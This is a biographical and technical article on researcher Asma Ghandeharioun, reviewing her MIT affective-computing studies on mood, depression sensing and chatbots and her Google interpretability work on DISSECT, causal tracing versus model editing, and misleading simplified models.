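# Asma Ghandeharioun: from affective computing at the MIT Media Lab to interpretability at Google DeepMind

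## Education, posts and present role

Asma Ghandeharioun is a computer scientist who studies what happens inside language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini. She is a senior research scientist on the People + AI Research (PAIR) team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In late November 2026, her Google Research staff page still listed her in that post and described her aim as aligning AI with human values by understanding and controlling models better.

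Ghandeharioun did her doctorate in affective computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The field studies machines that detect, respond to or influence human emotion. Most of her papers from those years are about mood, wellbeing and conversation. Since 2022, all her conference papers have been about interpretability, the study of how a trained model reaches its outputs.

### From Sharif to MIT

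Ghandeharioun won a silver medal in Iran's national informatics olympiad the year before she enrolled at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, where she studied computer engineering from 2009 to 2014. As an undergraduate, she joined researchers who were using data mining to diagnose coronary artery disease, and she lists six papers with them from 2012 and 2013 in her CV. In the summer of 2013, she was a research intern with the human-computer interaction group at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

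Ghandeharioun's choice of MIT goes back to a talk by Rosalind Picard, a professor there, which she came across one night when she was 20. She recalls it in the acknowledgments of her doctoral thesis, *Towards Human-Centered Optimality Criteria* (2021). Picard was describing how to detect epileptic seizures with a wearable sensor that tracks electrodermal activity, the small changes in the skin's electrical conductance that come with sweating. Ghandeharioun realized that one could do "cool computational work AND help people". She spent weeks reading about Picard's group and then shaped her bachelor's thesis to match its work. The result was Dr. Tick, an Android application that measured heart rate and breathing rate on a phone. A few months later she applied to the lab.

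She joined it in September 2014 and stayed until June 2021. She earned a master's degree in 2016 and a doctorate in 2021, both in Media Arts and Sciences under Picard. Her master's thesis, BrightBeat, was about slowing people's breathing to calm them. David Sontag, a computer scientist at MIT, and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University sat on her doctoral committee as outside readers.

Picard's group began with computer vision and pattern analysis, developing ways to search collections of images and video, and by its own account it largely ignored emotion at first. The MIT Media Lab, in *Affective Computing group*, now describes the aim as advancing human wellbeing through new ways to "communicate, understand, and respond to emotion". The group kept much the same technical tools when it changed its name, but it now works from the premise that emotion affects how people perceive, learn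 and behave, so a machine that ignores emotion will serve them worse. For example, Ghandeharioun writes in her thesis that a to-do list could suggest creative tasks when its user is in a good mood, and that an automated tutor could adjust to a student's emotional state because that state affects what the student remembers. The group's more serious applications are in health, and Ghandeharioun did much of her own work there with clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital. Her CV also lists a $2.5 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health for 2019 to 2023, whose principal investigators were Picard and Paola Pedrelli, one of Ghandeharioun's collaborators at the hospital.

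Ghandeharioun did three internships during her doctorate. At Microsoft Research, in the summer of 2017, Mary Czerwinski and Daniel McDuff let her design and run a study from start to finish. She later published two papers on emotionally aware chatbots with them and Kael Rowan. She went to Google as a software engineering intern in the summer of 2018 and returned as a research intern from September 2019 to January 2020. She thanks her Google hosts, Brendan Jou and Brian Eoff, for "opening doors to new research directions", and both co-authored the two thesis chapters closest to interpretability. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, co-authored one of those chapters. Ghandeharioun met Kim over coffee at a computer vision conference, and they became long-term collaborators.

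### Google, PAIR and the move of 2024

Ghandeharioun joined Google Research in New York as a research scientist in September 2021. Google's PAIR team was then four years old. Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, had announced it as an effort to "study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems". 9to5Google reported in 2017 that the team had 12 full-time staff and belonged to Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. The team has always combined research with public explanation, publishing papers, a guidebook for designers, software for inspecting models, and interactive web essays called Explorables. Ghandeharioun has co-written two Explorables, one on whether models memorize or generalize and one on Patchscopes, her method for making a model describe its internal states.

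In May 2024 Ghandeharioun moved from Google Research to Google DeepMind and became a senior research scientist. She seems to have stayed on the same team, since she listed it as PAIR at Google Research on an older version of her homepage and lists it as PAIR at Google DeepMind in her current biography.

Circumstances suggest that Google moved the whole PAIR team to Google DeepMind. Dixon and Terry (2023), then PAIR's co-leads, wrote in *Responsible AI at Google Research* that the team was part of Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology within Google Research. Eleven months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the research division's Responsible AI teams would move to Google DeepMind to work closer to the people who build the models. Ghandeharioun moved within weeks. An earlier version of Google Research's *Lucas Dixon* page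 also lists Dixon, her frequent co-author, at Google DeepMind while he was still co-leading PAIR, a role he has since given up. But Pichai did not name PAIR, so his memo is consistent with a transfer of the team but does not establish one.

PAIR is also easy to confuse with Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described that team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that researchers can check on today's models. Ghandeharioun works on some of the same problems at PAIR, which originally studied how people and AI systems interact.

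Outside Google, she has been a senior area chair since 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, who supervise the reviewers of individual papers. She had earlier received a NeurIPS award as an outstanding area chair. In 2023 she helped organize a workshop on responsible, human-centered AI at AAAI, another major conference.

A fair part of Ghandeharioun's recent research has come from student projects she supervised. She lists three doctoral interns she mentored at Google (Peter Hase, Dan Friedman and Michael Lepori), and each was first author of a paper that listed her last, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher. At MIT she mentored four master's and undergraduate students, some of whom she names in her thesis as collaborators.

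### What is inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, a computer tunes those numbers until the function predicts well how a piece of text continues. The model handles text in units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may be split into several. To write a reply, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

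The model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, so the list for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence. The lists then pass through the model's layers, a series of often several dozen processing steps. At each layer, the model recomputes every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden representation. A model with 40 layers that reads a 20-token question computes 800 of these, and each may be thousands of numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next.

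An example from Lepori, Michael Mozer and Ghandeharioun shows why these lists are worth examining. In their abstract, which Google Research reproduces, a model is told that John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, then asked whether he can make an ATM transaction. A human reader pictures a river and answers no. To reach that answer, the model must first update its list for "bank" to reflect that John is fishing, then carry the corrected meaning into its list for the question mark. The researchers hypothesize that models sometimes do this in the wrong order. If the model carries over the meaning of "bank" too early, at a layer where the word could still mean a financial institution, it may answer yes. Someone who saw only the wrong answer could not tell whether the model had made this error or lacked information about fishing.

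Interpretability research tries to recover that kind of explanation. People who have the model can print out every number in it, but the numbers mean nothing to a reader. The organizers of a 2026 workshop at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, trace the effort back to the expert systems of the 1980s. In IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability*, they describe its current form, mechanistic interpretability, as an attempt to reverse-engineer networks and explain how their parts give rise to their behaviour. They add that experience has shown that even an untrained model can yield explanations that look compelling.

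A plausible explanation of how a model works is weak evidence by itself. A stronger test is to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour shifts as the explanation predicts. Ghandeharioun has somewhat specialised in these tests, beginning with a 2023 study with Hase of where models store facts. She titled a talk that year "When interpretability does (not) lead to better control", and a 2024 talk had "from Illusions to Opportunities" in its title.

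### Two kinds of interpretation

Ghandeharioun had worked out how the emotional and technical sides of her research fit together before she joined PAIR. She opens her thesis by criticizing deployed machine learning because some models assign risk disproportionately to certain demographic groups and some base their predictions on spurious correlations. As a remedy, she argues that people and machines should understand each other, as people do when they communicate well. This raises two problems, how machines can interpret people and how people can interpret machines.

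In her thesis, Ghandeharioun draws these two kinds of interpretation as the axes of a graph. The horizontal axis is for people interpreting machines, and a method sits further along it the more freely it lets someone investigate a model. A tool that can answer "what if" questions, such as how a photograph would have to differ for a classifier to label it differently, sits further along than an estimate of how uncertain a prediction is. The vertical axis is for machines interpreting people, and a method sits higher the more fully it takes a person's state into account. She claims that progress along both axes brings a system closer to what she calls human-centered optimality.

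The graph is useful as a map but not as a measurement, because its axes have no units and no experiment could confirm where a study belongs on it. Four projects from her doctorate appear on it. Two belong to the vertical axis: one estimates the severity of depression from wristband and phone data, and the other judges chatbots partly by the emotional signals in their conversations. DISSECT, a method that generates images to show what influences a classifier, belongs to the horizontal axis. The fourth project, a model that reads emotions from photographs of faces, belongs to both because it also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps people interpret the model.

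On the vertical axis, the practical difficulty is the burden on the person. The simplest way for a machine to learn how someone feels is to ask, but patients tire of daily questionnaires and chatbot users rarely stop to rate the chatbot. Ghandeharioun proposed using signals people already produce: their movement and skin conductance, how they use their phones, and the social cues in what they type.

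## Measuring mood and wellbeing, and judging conversations

### BrightBeat

In *BrightBeat*, her master's project, Ghandeharioun (2016) looked for a way to calm people by slowing their breathing without making them stop what they were doing. People breathe faster under stress, and slowing their breathing on purpose tends to calm them. Her software ran on ordinary personal devices. It played sounds or changed the screen in a rhythm that resembled breathing but was slower than the user's own, and another version worked through touch. She hoped that users would match the rhythm without concentrating on it.

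*BrightBeat* (Ghandeharioun and Picard, 2017), a short paper, reports a randomized, placebo-controlled trial of the intervention of the same name with 32 people doing work tasks. BrightBeat slowed their breathing significantly, and the effect lasted. Participants also said they felt calmer and more focused. The breathing result is firmer because the researchers measured it directly, while the other results relied on self-reports.

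Ghandeharioun later helped test spoken or musical cues of this kind on 24 drivers. Drivers' breathing slowed more when they consciously followed the guidance than when it was meant to work unnoticed, but they also made more driving mistakes.

### Estimating depression from wristbands and phones

Her main project on reading people's states was about depression. Clinicians usually measure its severity by interviewing the patient and scoring the answers on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS), which runs from 0 to 52. A score of 7 or less is normal, and 23 or more means very severe depression. Interviews take time, so patients can get worse between visits without anyone noticing. Pedrelli, Fedor and colleagues write in *Monitoring Changes in Depression Severity Using Wearable and Mobile Sensors* (2020) that many primary care doctors wait up to 12 weeks before adjusting a medication that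 isn't working. The team wanted to use wristbands and phones to estimate the score between visits.

Szymon Fedor of Picard's group wrote the original grant proposal and managed much of the project. Clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, including Paola Pedrelli, David Mischoulon, Dawn Ionescu and Jonathan Alpert, helped recruit the patients and gather the clinical scores. Ghandeharioun cleaned the data and built the models for the first study, which she had begun as coursework for David Sontag's class on machine learning for health care.

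That study, published in 2017 and expanded in her thesis, followed 12 patients for eight weeks. Each patient wore a sensor on each wrist that recorded skin conductance, temperature and movement. A phone app logged calls, texts, location, screen use and the types of apps in use, but not the content of any message. Ghandeharioun computed more than 700 features from these records. One was a sleep regularity index, which measures how consistently a person is asleep or awake at the same time on successive days.

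She had 540 daily records from the wristbands but only 59 clinical scores, and a model with 700 features can easily fit coincidences in so few examples. So she first trained a regression to estimate the clinical scores from the patients' daily survey reports of positive and negative emotion. Its root mean squared error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight, was 2.8 points on clinical scores she had held back, compared with 6.8 for always guessing the average. She then used the regression to fill in scores for the days between visits, which gave her more than 500 scored days.

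A second set of models learned to predict these filled-in scores from the wristband and phone data alone. Ghandeharioun tested them against the clinicians' real scores, and the best combination had an error of 4.5 points, compared with 7.1 for guessing the average.

She describes this as a low relative error, and it looks small on a 52-point scale, but an error of 4.5 points can easily put a patient in the wrong category. Moderate depression covers only scores from 14 to 18, and severe depression 19 to 22. The test was also probably easier than real use would be, because the training data included other days from the same patients, and most of the clinical scores in the test seem to have been used to fit the survey regression that produced the training scores.

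Ghandeharioun also compared the days on which the model predicted the most and least severe depression. On the days with the most severe predictions, patients slept less regularly, moved less, received fewer texts and varied their location less. Their skin conductance also differed more between the right and left wrists. These are plausible signs of depression, but she chose the days using the model's predictions, so the comparison mainly shows what the model relied on.

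Early in the study, one patient's surveys suggested a quick recovery, while the sensor-based prediction showed only slight improvement. A clinician on the team suspected a placebo effect, since many patients feel better soon after joining a study and then slip back. If the clinician was right, the sensor-based prediction was more accurate than the surveys, though a single case isn't enough to establish what sensors add.

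### The patient's own median

Pedrelli and colleagues then extended the study to 31 of the 41 enrolled patients. They no longer filled in missing scores. They trained models only on the clinical scores, to predict how much each patient's score had changed since the screening visit, and tested the models in two ways.

In the time-split test, the models trained on each patient's first three scores after screening and predicted the last two, which resembles a clinic tracking patients it already knows. In the user-split test, the researchers held back a fifth of the patients entirely, which resembles using the system on somebody new. The mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and actual scores) ranged from 3.88 to 4.74 points across both tests.

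The simplest baseline in the time-split test was the median of the patient's own earlier scores, which needs no sensors and had an error of 3.28 points. The best model, which used only phone data, had an error of 3.88, and a model that also used the wristbands had an error of 4.66. The difference between the best model and the median was not statistically significant, but nothing suggested that the model was better. Ghandeharioun reports this in her thesis and says it isn't surprising. Many earlier studies had never compared their models with a personal baseline, and when other researchers repeated such studies with that comparison, the models did not beat the baseline.

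Pedrelli and colleagues emphasize that their best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the clinicians' scores, higher than in two comparable studies. Predicting each patient's own median score at every visit gave a correlation of 0.81. This is possible only because patients differed from one another much more than each of them changed over eight weeks. A prediction that never changes is no use to a doctor, but since it correlates so well, a model can also look accurate by learning which patients are usually the most depressed, without detecting whether anyone is getting better or worse.

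Picard, the senior researcher on the study, co-founded Empatica, which makes the wristbands. The paper discloses that she owned stock in the company and chaired its board.

In *Mixed Effects Random Forests for Personalised Predictions of Clinical Depression Severity*, Lewis, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2021) tried to improve on the personal baseline by building it into the model. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the mixed-effects version, the predicted score for a patient is *f*(*x*) + *b*, where *f*(*x*) is the forest's prediction from the sensor data *x*, based on patterns shared by all patients, and *b* is a fixed adjustment for that patient. Because *b* accounts for the patient's usual level, the forest can use the sensor data mainly to predict departures from it.

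This worked for patients whose earlier scores were in the training data. A new patient has no scores from which to estimate *b*, so the model uses only the shared forest, and it then did worse than repeating the score from the screening visit. The table gives the mean absolute errors in HDRS points. For each test by Pedrelli and colleagues, it shows the best of the three models.

| Study and test | Simple rule | Error of the rule | Error of the model |
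|---|---|---|---|
| Pedrelli and colleagues, known patients | Patient's own median | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Pedrelli and colleagues, new patients | Screening score | 4.24 | 4.08 |
| Lewis and colleagues, known patients | Patient's own median | 3.45 | 3.17 |
| Lewis and colleagues, new patients | Screening score | 4.20 | 4.74 |

The gain for known patients was statistically significant but only about a quarter of a point. Lewis and colleagues argue that an error of about 3.2 points is still small enough to flag a relapse in a recovered patient, whose score would jump from near 0 to 15 or more. This is reasonable if the model's error stays the same during a large change, but Pedrelli and colleagues had cautioned that symptoms varied little among these 31 patients.

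These studies are several years old, and the evidence that sensors can follow a patient's depression over time is still thin. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a systematic review published in August 2025, screened 12,997 articles from 2012 to 2022. It found nine studies that had tracked people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks, longer than Ghandeharioun's studies ran. Only one of the nine successfully distinguished between worsening, relapse and recovery.

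Sensors have not replaced questionnaires. *Sensor‐Equipped Digital Technologies for Monitoring and Detecting Depressive Disorders*, a review from March 2026, lists a system that combines continuous Fitbit tracking with a weekly symptom survey. As of 2026, sensor-based prediction of depression is best regarded as a research method that may supplement clinical assessment, and there is little evidence that it could replace it.

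### EMMA, an emotion-aware chatbot

At Microsoft Research, Ghandeharioun worked on responding to people's moods as well as measuring them. *EMMA* (Ghandeharioun, McDuff and colleagues, 2018) describes a phone chatbot that suggested short wellbeing exercises. Five times a day, users marked their mood on a square grid, with one axis running from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and the other from low to high energy (arousal). EMMA then offered an activity suited to the quarter of the grid they had marked, such as calling a friend to share a good mood.

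The trial lasted two weeks and had 39 participants, all Microsoft staff or others working there, and generally in good mental health. The researchers randomly assigned 19 to EMMA and 20 to a control version. Both versions chose activities to match the user's mood, but only EMMA used emotional language. To someone feeling low, EMMA might begin with "Feeling glum?", while the control version said, "Okay. Let's try an intervention then." The comparison therefore tested the chatbot's tone, which made no clear difference. EMMA's users responded somewhat faster and more often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

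In the second week, a model took over estimating users' moods. It relied mainly on the phone's location, because too much of the other sensor data was missing. The abstract's claim that the system can detect mood "purely from smartphone sensor data" is overstated, because the model also used each person's gender and answers to questionnaires about personality and mental health.

The model predicted whether a user's mood was pleasant or unpleasant with 82.2% accuracy, about the same as the 82.3% from always guessing the more common answer. It did better on energy, with 65.7% against a baseline of 48.0%. In earlier tests, models that predicted energy directly had done no better than the baseline. Accuracy rose only when the researchers had the model start from each person's average and predict departures from it. They did not report how well the average would have done alone, so, as in the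 depression studies, it isn't clear how much the phone data added.

The team found that users liked the chatbot about equally in both weeks, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Ghandeharioun and colleagues take this as a sign that automatic mood detection, even with mistakes, could spare people the effort of reporting their moods. The result is encouraging but indirect, because participants were still filling in the mood grid during the second week. The team also measured how users responded to the exercises and what they thought of the chatbot, but didn't test whether the exercises improved their wellbeing.

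The users' comments were perhaps more useful. Several disliked being interrupted with an exercise when they were already happy, and one said this tended to make their mood worse. Another was working remotely when the chatbot suggested walking to a colleague's office. The researchers concluded that such a system should not interrupt people who are in a good mood, and that it should keep its suggestions short and let users decline them.

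EMMA built on a simpler chatbot that only asked people about their moods. Ghandeharioun, McDuff and colleagues tested the simpler chatbot for a week, also with 39 participants, in *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (2019). People reported positive moods more often when the chatbot was empathetic, and extraverts liked the emotion-aware version significantly more than introverts did.

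### Judging chatbots by whole conversations

While EMMA picked its sentences from a script, Ghandeharioun's next work on chatbots was about programs that wrote their own replies and how to judge their quality. She, Natasha Jaques and Judy Hanwen Shen were joint first authors of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2019. Their chatbots were recurrent neural networks, an older design than today's language models, and were trained on film dialogue or casual conversations from Reddit.

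Researchers usually tested such chatbots by showing people a few lines of dialogue and a single reply. People can't tell from one reply whether a chatbot repeats itself. In Ghandeharioun's example, a chatbot answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which is sensible on its own, but in a real conversation the same chatbot apologized over and over, whatever the user told it. The people rating single replies also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

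The team therefore built a website where people chatted with a bot for at least three turns and then rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, variety, relevance and empathy. They collected 565 ratings of 12 chatbots. All the bots scored poorly on quality, with averages from 2.0 to 2.9. People gave significantly higher ratings to the six bots that had extra training to represent the emotional tone and meaning of each message. When raters saw only single replies, the same comparison was too noisy to interpret with confidence.

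Conversations with people are slow and expensive to collect, so the team looked for an automatic substitute. They started from signs that a conversation is going well:

- **Sentiment:** how positive the user's messages are, whether they become more positive after the bot replies, and how often the user types "ha".
- **Coherence:** how close the bot's replies are in meaning to what the user has just written.
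- **Engagement:** how much the user writes, and whether the bot asks questions.

Each sign gives a number, *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on. The researchers combined these numbers into one score, λ₀ + λ₁*M*₁ + λ₂*M*₂ + …, and chose the weights λ that best predicted people's ratings of quality. To test the score on a bot, they set the weights using only conversations with the other bots. They then had the bot hold 100 ten-turn conversations with itself, feeding each reply back in as the next message. The average score over these conversations was their prediction of how people would rate the bot.

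For overall quality, the predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings, while earlier automatic measures had stayed below 0.5. The thesis reports in one place that the correlation was above 0.7 for all the human ratings, but its detailed results show 0.83 for empathy, 0.64 for variety, 0.46 for fluency and only 0.26 for whether replies related to what the user had said. The last result makes sense, because there is no user to respond to when a bot talks to itself. The test also covered only 12 bots, so an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Self-play was a promising way to compare these chatbots cheaply, but it would need new testing on modern ones.

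Ghandeharioun also warns against training a chatbot to maximize the score. She cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. For example, asking questions is a sign of good listening between people, but the bots that asked the most questions in self-play tended to get lower ratings from people.

In a 2020 follow-up, Jaques, Shen, Ghandeharioun and their colleagues nevertheless trained chatbots on some of these signals. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. The rewards came from implicit feedback such as laughter and positive sentiment, so users didn't have to rate anything. Because a chatbot that learns directly from live users may be taught to be abusive, the team recorded conversations first and trained the model offline on the recordings.

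A model trained offline can overestimate the value of replies that never occur in the recordings, and no user is there to react badly to them. The researchers therefore penalized the model according to how far its probabilities for the next word moved from those of the original language model. They also used low estimates for replies whose value was uncertain. In a test with 80 users, the resulting chatbot did significantly better than ones trained with existing offline methods. In her thesis, Ghandeharioun noted that other researchers had also kept a model close to its starting point in this way and had reported success.

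## Explaining classifiers and testing explanations

### Label noise and missing data

People who label the emotions in photographs of faces often disagree, much as the people rating single chatbot replies did. One annotator sees fear where another sees surprise, and neither is clearly wrong. A classifier trained on such labels may be uncertain about a face because people are, or because its training data contained few faces like it. Ghandeharioun, her Google hosts Eoff and Jou, and Picard tried to separate these two sources of uncertainty in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration* (2019).

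The researchers used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network on a photograph many times and switches off a different random part of it each time. Every run gives a probability for each emotion. The entropy of those probabilities, *H*, is zero when one emotion gets all the probability and highest when all the emotions are equally likely. The researchers took *H* of the average prediction as the total uncertainty and the average *H* of the separate runs as the part due to noise (aleatoric uncertainty). They subtracted the second from the first to get the part due to gaps in what the model had learned (epistemic uncertainty).

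Suppose there are only two runs. If both give fear 50% and surprise 50%, each run is as uncertain as their average, so all the uncertainty counts as noise. If one gives fear 100% and the other surprise 100%, only their average is uncertain, so all the uncertainty counts as a gap in learning.

Each photograph had labels from at least ten people, so the team could compare the model's uncertainty with human disagreement. Aleatoric uncertainty correlated with disagreement at 0.30, while epistemic uncertainty had essentially no correlation (−0.03), a contrast that the theory predicts. But a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so aleatoric uncertainty could not replace asking several annotators.

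The photographs with the highest epistemic uncertainty included some of dark-skinned people, one of a face turned away from the camera and one of a very brightly lit face, even where almost all the annotators agreed. The researchers blamed the photographs used in an earlier stage of training, which showed mostly white celebrities active between 1940 and 2014. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of examples, and the team did not report error rates by skin tone.

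Accuracy rose slightly, from 54.8% for an ordinary network to 56.9%. Excluding the quarter of photographs with the most aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy on the rest to 62.5%, while excluding the quarter with the most epistemic uncertainty raised it to only 57.5%. These figures come from a single run.

The 2019 paper also presented total uncertainty as a guide to calibration, which is whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. The evidence was a correlation between total uncertainty and the Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. In her thesis, Ghandeharioun kept the numbers but said they concerned the accuracy of probabilistic predictions.

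### DISSECT

An uncertainty score can flag a doubtful prediction, but it doesn't show what the classifier relied on. Heatmaps, a common kind of explanation, highlight the part of an image that mattered. For a photograph of a mole, a heatmap might highlight the mole itself without showing a doctor how it would have to look for the classifier to call it malignant. An altered photograph could show this, but a single one might still mislead, because a classifier can base a decision on several features, and some may be bad grounds for it, such as a surgeon's pen marks on the skin.

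In *DISSECT* (2021), Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues developed a way to generate several such alterations at once, each showing a different reason. They presented it at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022. Been Kim, whom Ghandeharioun had met over coffee, was a co-author.

Kim had previously led work on TCAV, a method for finding human concepts inside a vision model. Peter Hase, later one of Ghandeharioun's interns, described it on episode 35 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024). To find out how a model represents stripes, a researcher collects images with and without stripes and trains a small classifier to separate the model's hidden representations of them. The researcher therefore has to choose the concept in advance, whereas DISSECT is meant to find concepts that nobody has named yet.

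It trains three networks together, using the output of the classifier under study:

- The generator takes an image *x*, a concept number *k* and a target probability *α*. It alters the image along concept *k* until the classifier *f* gives roughly the target, so that *f*(*G*(*x*, *α*, *k*)) ≈ *α*.
- The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results.
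- The disentangler receives an image before and after the change and predicts which concept number the generator used. Training penalizes the generator when this prediction fails, so each number comes to stand for a visibly different change.

Two further penalties keep the rest of the image intact. One applies if the generator changes the image when the target probability equals the one the classifier already gives, and the other applies if reversing a change does not restore the original. The method uses no concept labels.

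After training, a user fixes *k* and raises *α* from 0 to 1. The resulting series of images is a concept traversal, in which one feature grows stronger as the classifier becomes more confident. The user then has to work out from the images what the feature is.

To test this, the team built a deliberately biased smile detector. They chose its training photographs so that everyone smiling had blond hair or bangs, while everyone else had dark hair and no bangs. DISSECT then produced two traversals for the detector. One mainly turned the hair blond, and the other added bangs without changing the hair colour. The team modified the strongest rival method to produce two traversals as well, but both made the same change. A separate classifier, trained to identify the concept behind each change, was right 95.0% of the time for DISSECT and 18.7% for the rival.

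DISSECT also exposed pen marks as a false cue in a classifier trained on artificial images of skin lesions. In both cases, however, the researchers had planted the flaw and knew what to look for. In the smile test, they planted two biases and asked for two concepts. An auditor with an unfamiliar classifier would not know how many concepts to ask for and might not recognize what a traversal showed. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss biases or produce concepts that mean nothing to people. They had not yet tested it with human participants, and it worked only on images.

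### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

DISSECT probes a classifier from outside by changing the input image. After joining Google in 2021, Ghandeharioun turned to explaining what happens inside language models and testing whether those explanations hold up when someone acts on them. The best known of these studies is *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which Hase led, with Bansal and Kim among the co-authors. NeurIPS made it a spotlight paper.

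The study concerns two techniques from Kevin Meng and colleagues. The first, causal tracing, is meant to locate where a model stores a fact. In one example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher runs the model again after adding random noise to the lists of numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, but restores one token's original hidden representation at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those representations carried information about the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of where the fact seems to be stored.

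The second technique, ROME, changes a fact by rewriting one weight matrix in a single layer. The model then completes a prompt with a new, false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The matrix belongs to the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token's list of numbers separately. Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit partly because causal tracing had shown the largest average effects there. This seems sound, since the obvious place to change a fact is where it is stored.

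An average can hide a lot of variation, so Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, already completed correctly. Many of these seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the layers usually edited with ROME and a related method, yet editing those layers still worked. The team then edited each fact at nine layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. They compared this score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

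Edits were generally no more successful when tracing effects were larger, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

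ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect how badly edits worked at the last layer. The broader tests are better evidence because they covered four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left far more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the prompt. The researchers admit that this task has little practical use.

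An edit can succeed at a layer other than the one causal tracing identifies, perhaps because a model builds up its answer over many layers and a change at one may override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues wrote that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," but left this hypothesis for others to test. They didn't conclude that causal tracing was wrong. It shows where information passes through the model during a run, whereas an editor needs to know where a change in the weights would have the most effect. Their experiments covered two models and short English statements of fact, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

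The result also weakens a common way of confirming an explanation, which is to edit the suggested location and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this method in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model, so a successful edit is little evidence that the behaviour resides at the edited location.

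Most later work on editing has accepted the finding and tried to work around it. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) starts from it and chooses layers by their gradients, which measure how strongly small changes to the weights would affect the old and new answers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives another reason to doubt causal tracing, which placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded. This is only an illustration, but anyone using tracing to edit that fact would have had to choose among three layers.

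Tracing can still point to a good place to edit, but a researcher has to check by editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, tracing scores correlated strongly with editing success in LLaDA (0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33). *Where Identity Lives* (2026) used tracing and tests on the weights to choose layers for making a model forget particular people, and the chosen layers did matter for removing those people selectively.

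### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a model before explaining it, because nobody can read thousands of numbers at once. One common approach is to keep only the few directions in which the hidden representations vary most. They check that the simplified model still gives the same answers as the original, then explain the simplified model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two models still agree on unfamiliar inputs. Dan Friedman of Princeton, another of Ghandeharioun's interns, led the study.

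The researchers trained small language models on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "([]{", for instance, the only correct closing bracket is "}". To get this right, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It uses attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current token (the query) with lists for the tokens so far (the keys) and draws most on the best matches. They reduced the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to as few as four.

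On bracket patterns from the training data, the four-dimensional version made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. It had kept whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar patterns, but had lost finer detail about the exact depth. Anyone who tested only those patterns would have thought the explanation complete and underestimated the original model.

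A different simplification, which made the model attend to a single bracket at a time, misled in the other direction. It matched the original model well until the nesting went deeper than anything in training. At those depths, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

The team found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java code. They simplified one component that seemed to help the model copy words from earlier in the text. On repeated words that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model's predictions matched 75% of the time in Java and as low as 61% in languages not in the training data. The gap was smaller for predictions that depend mostly on nearby text, and there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java.

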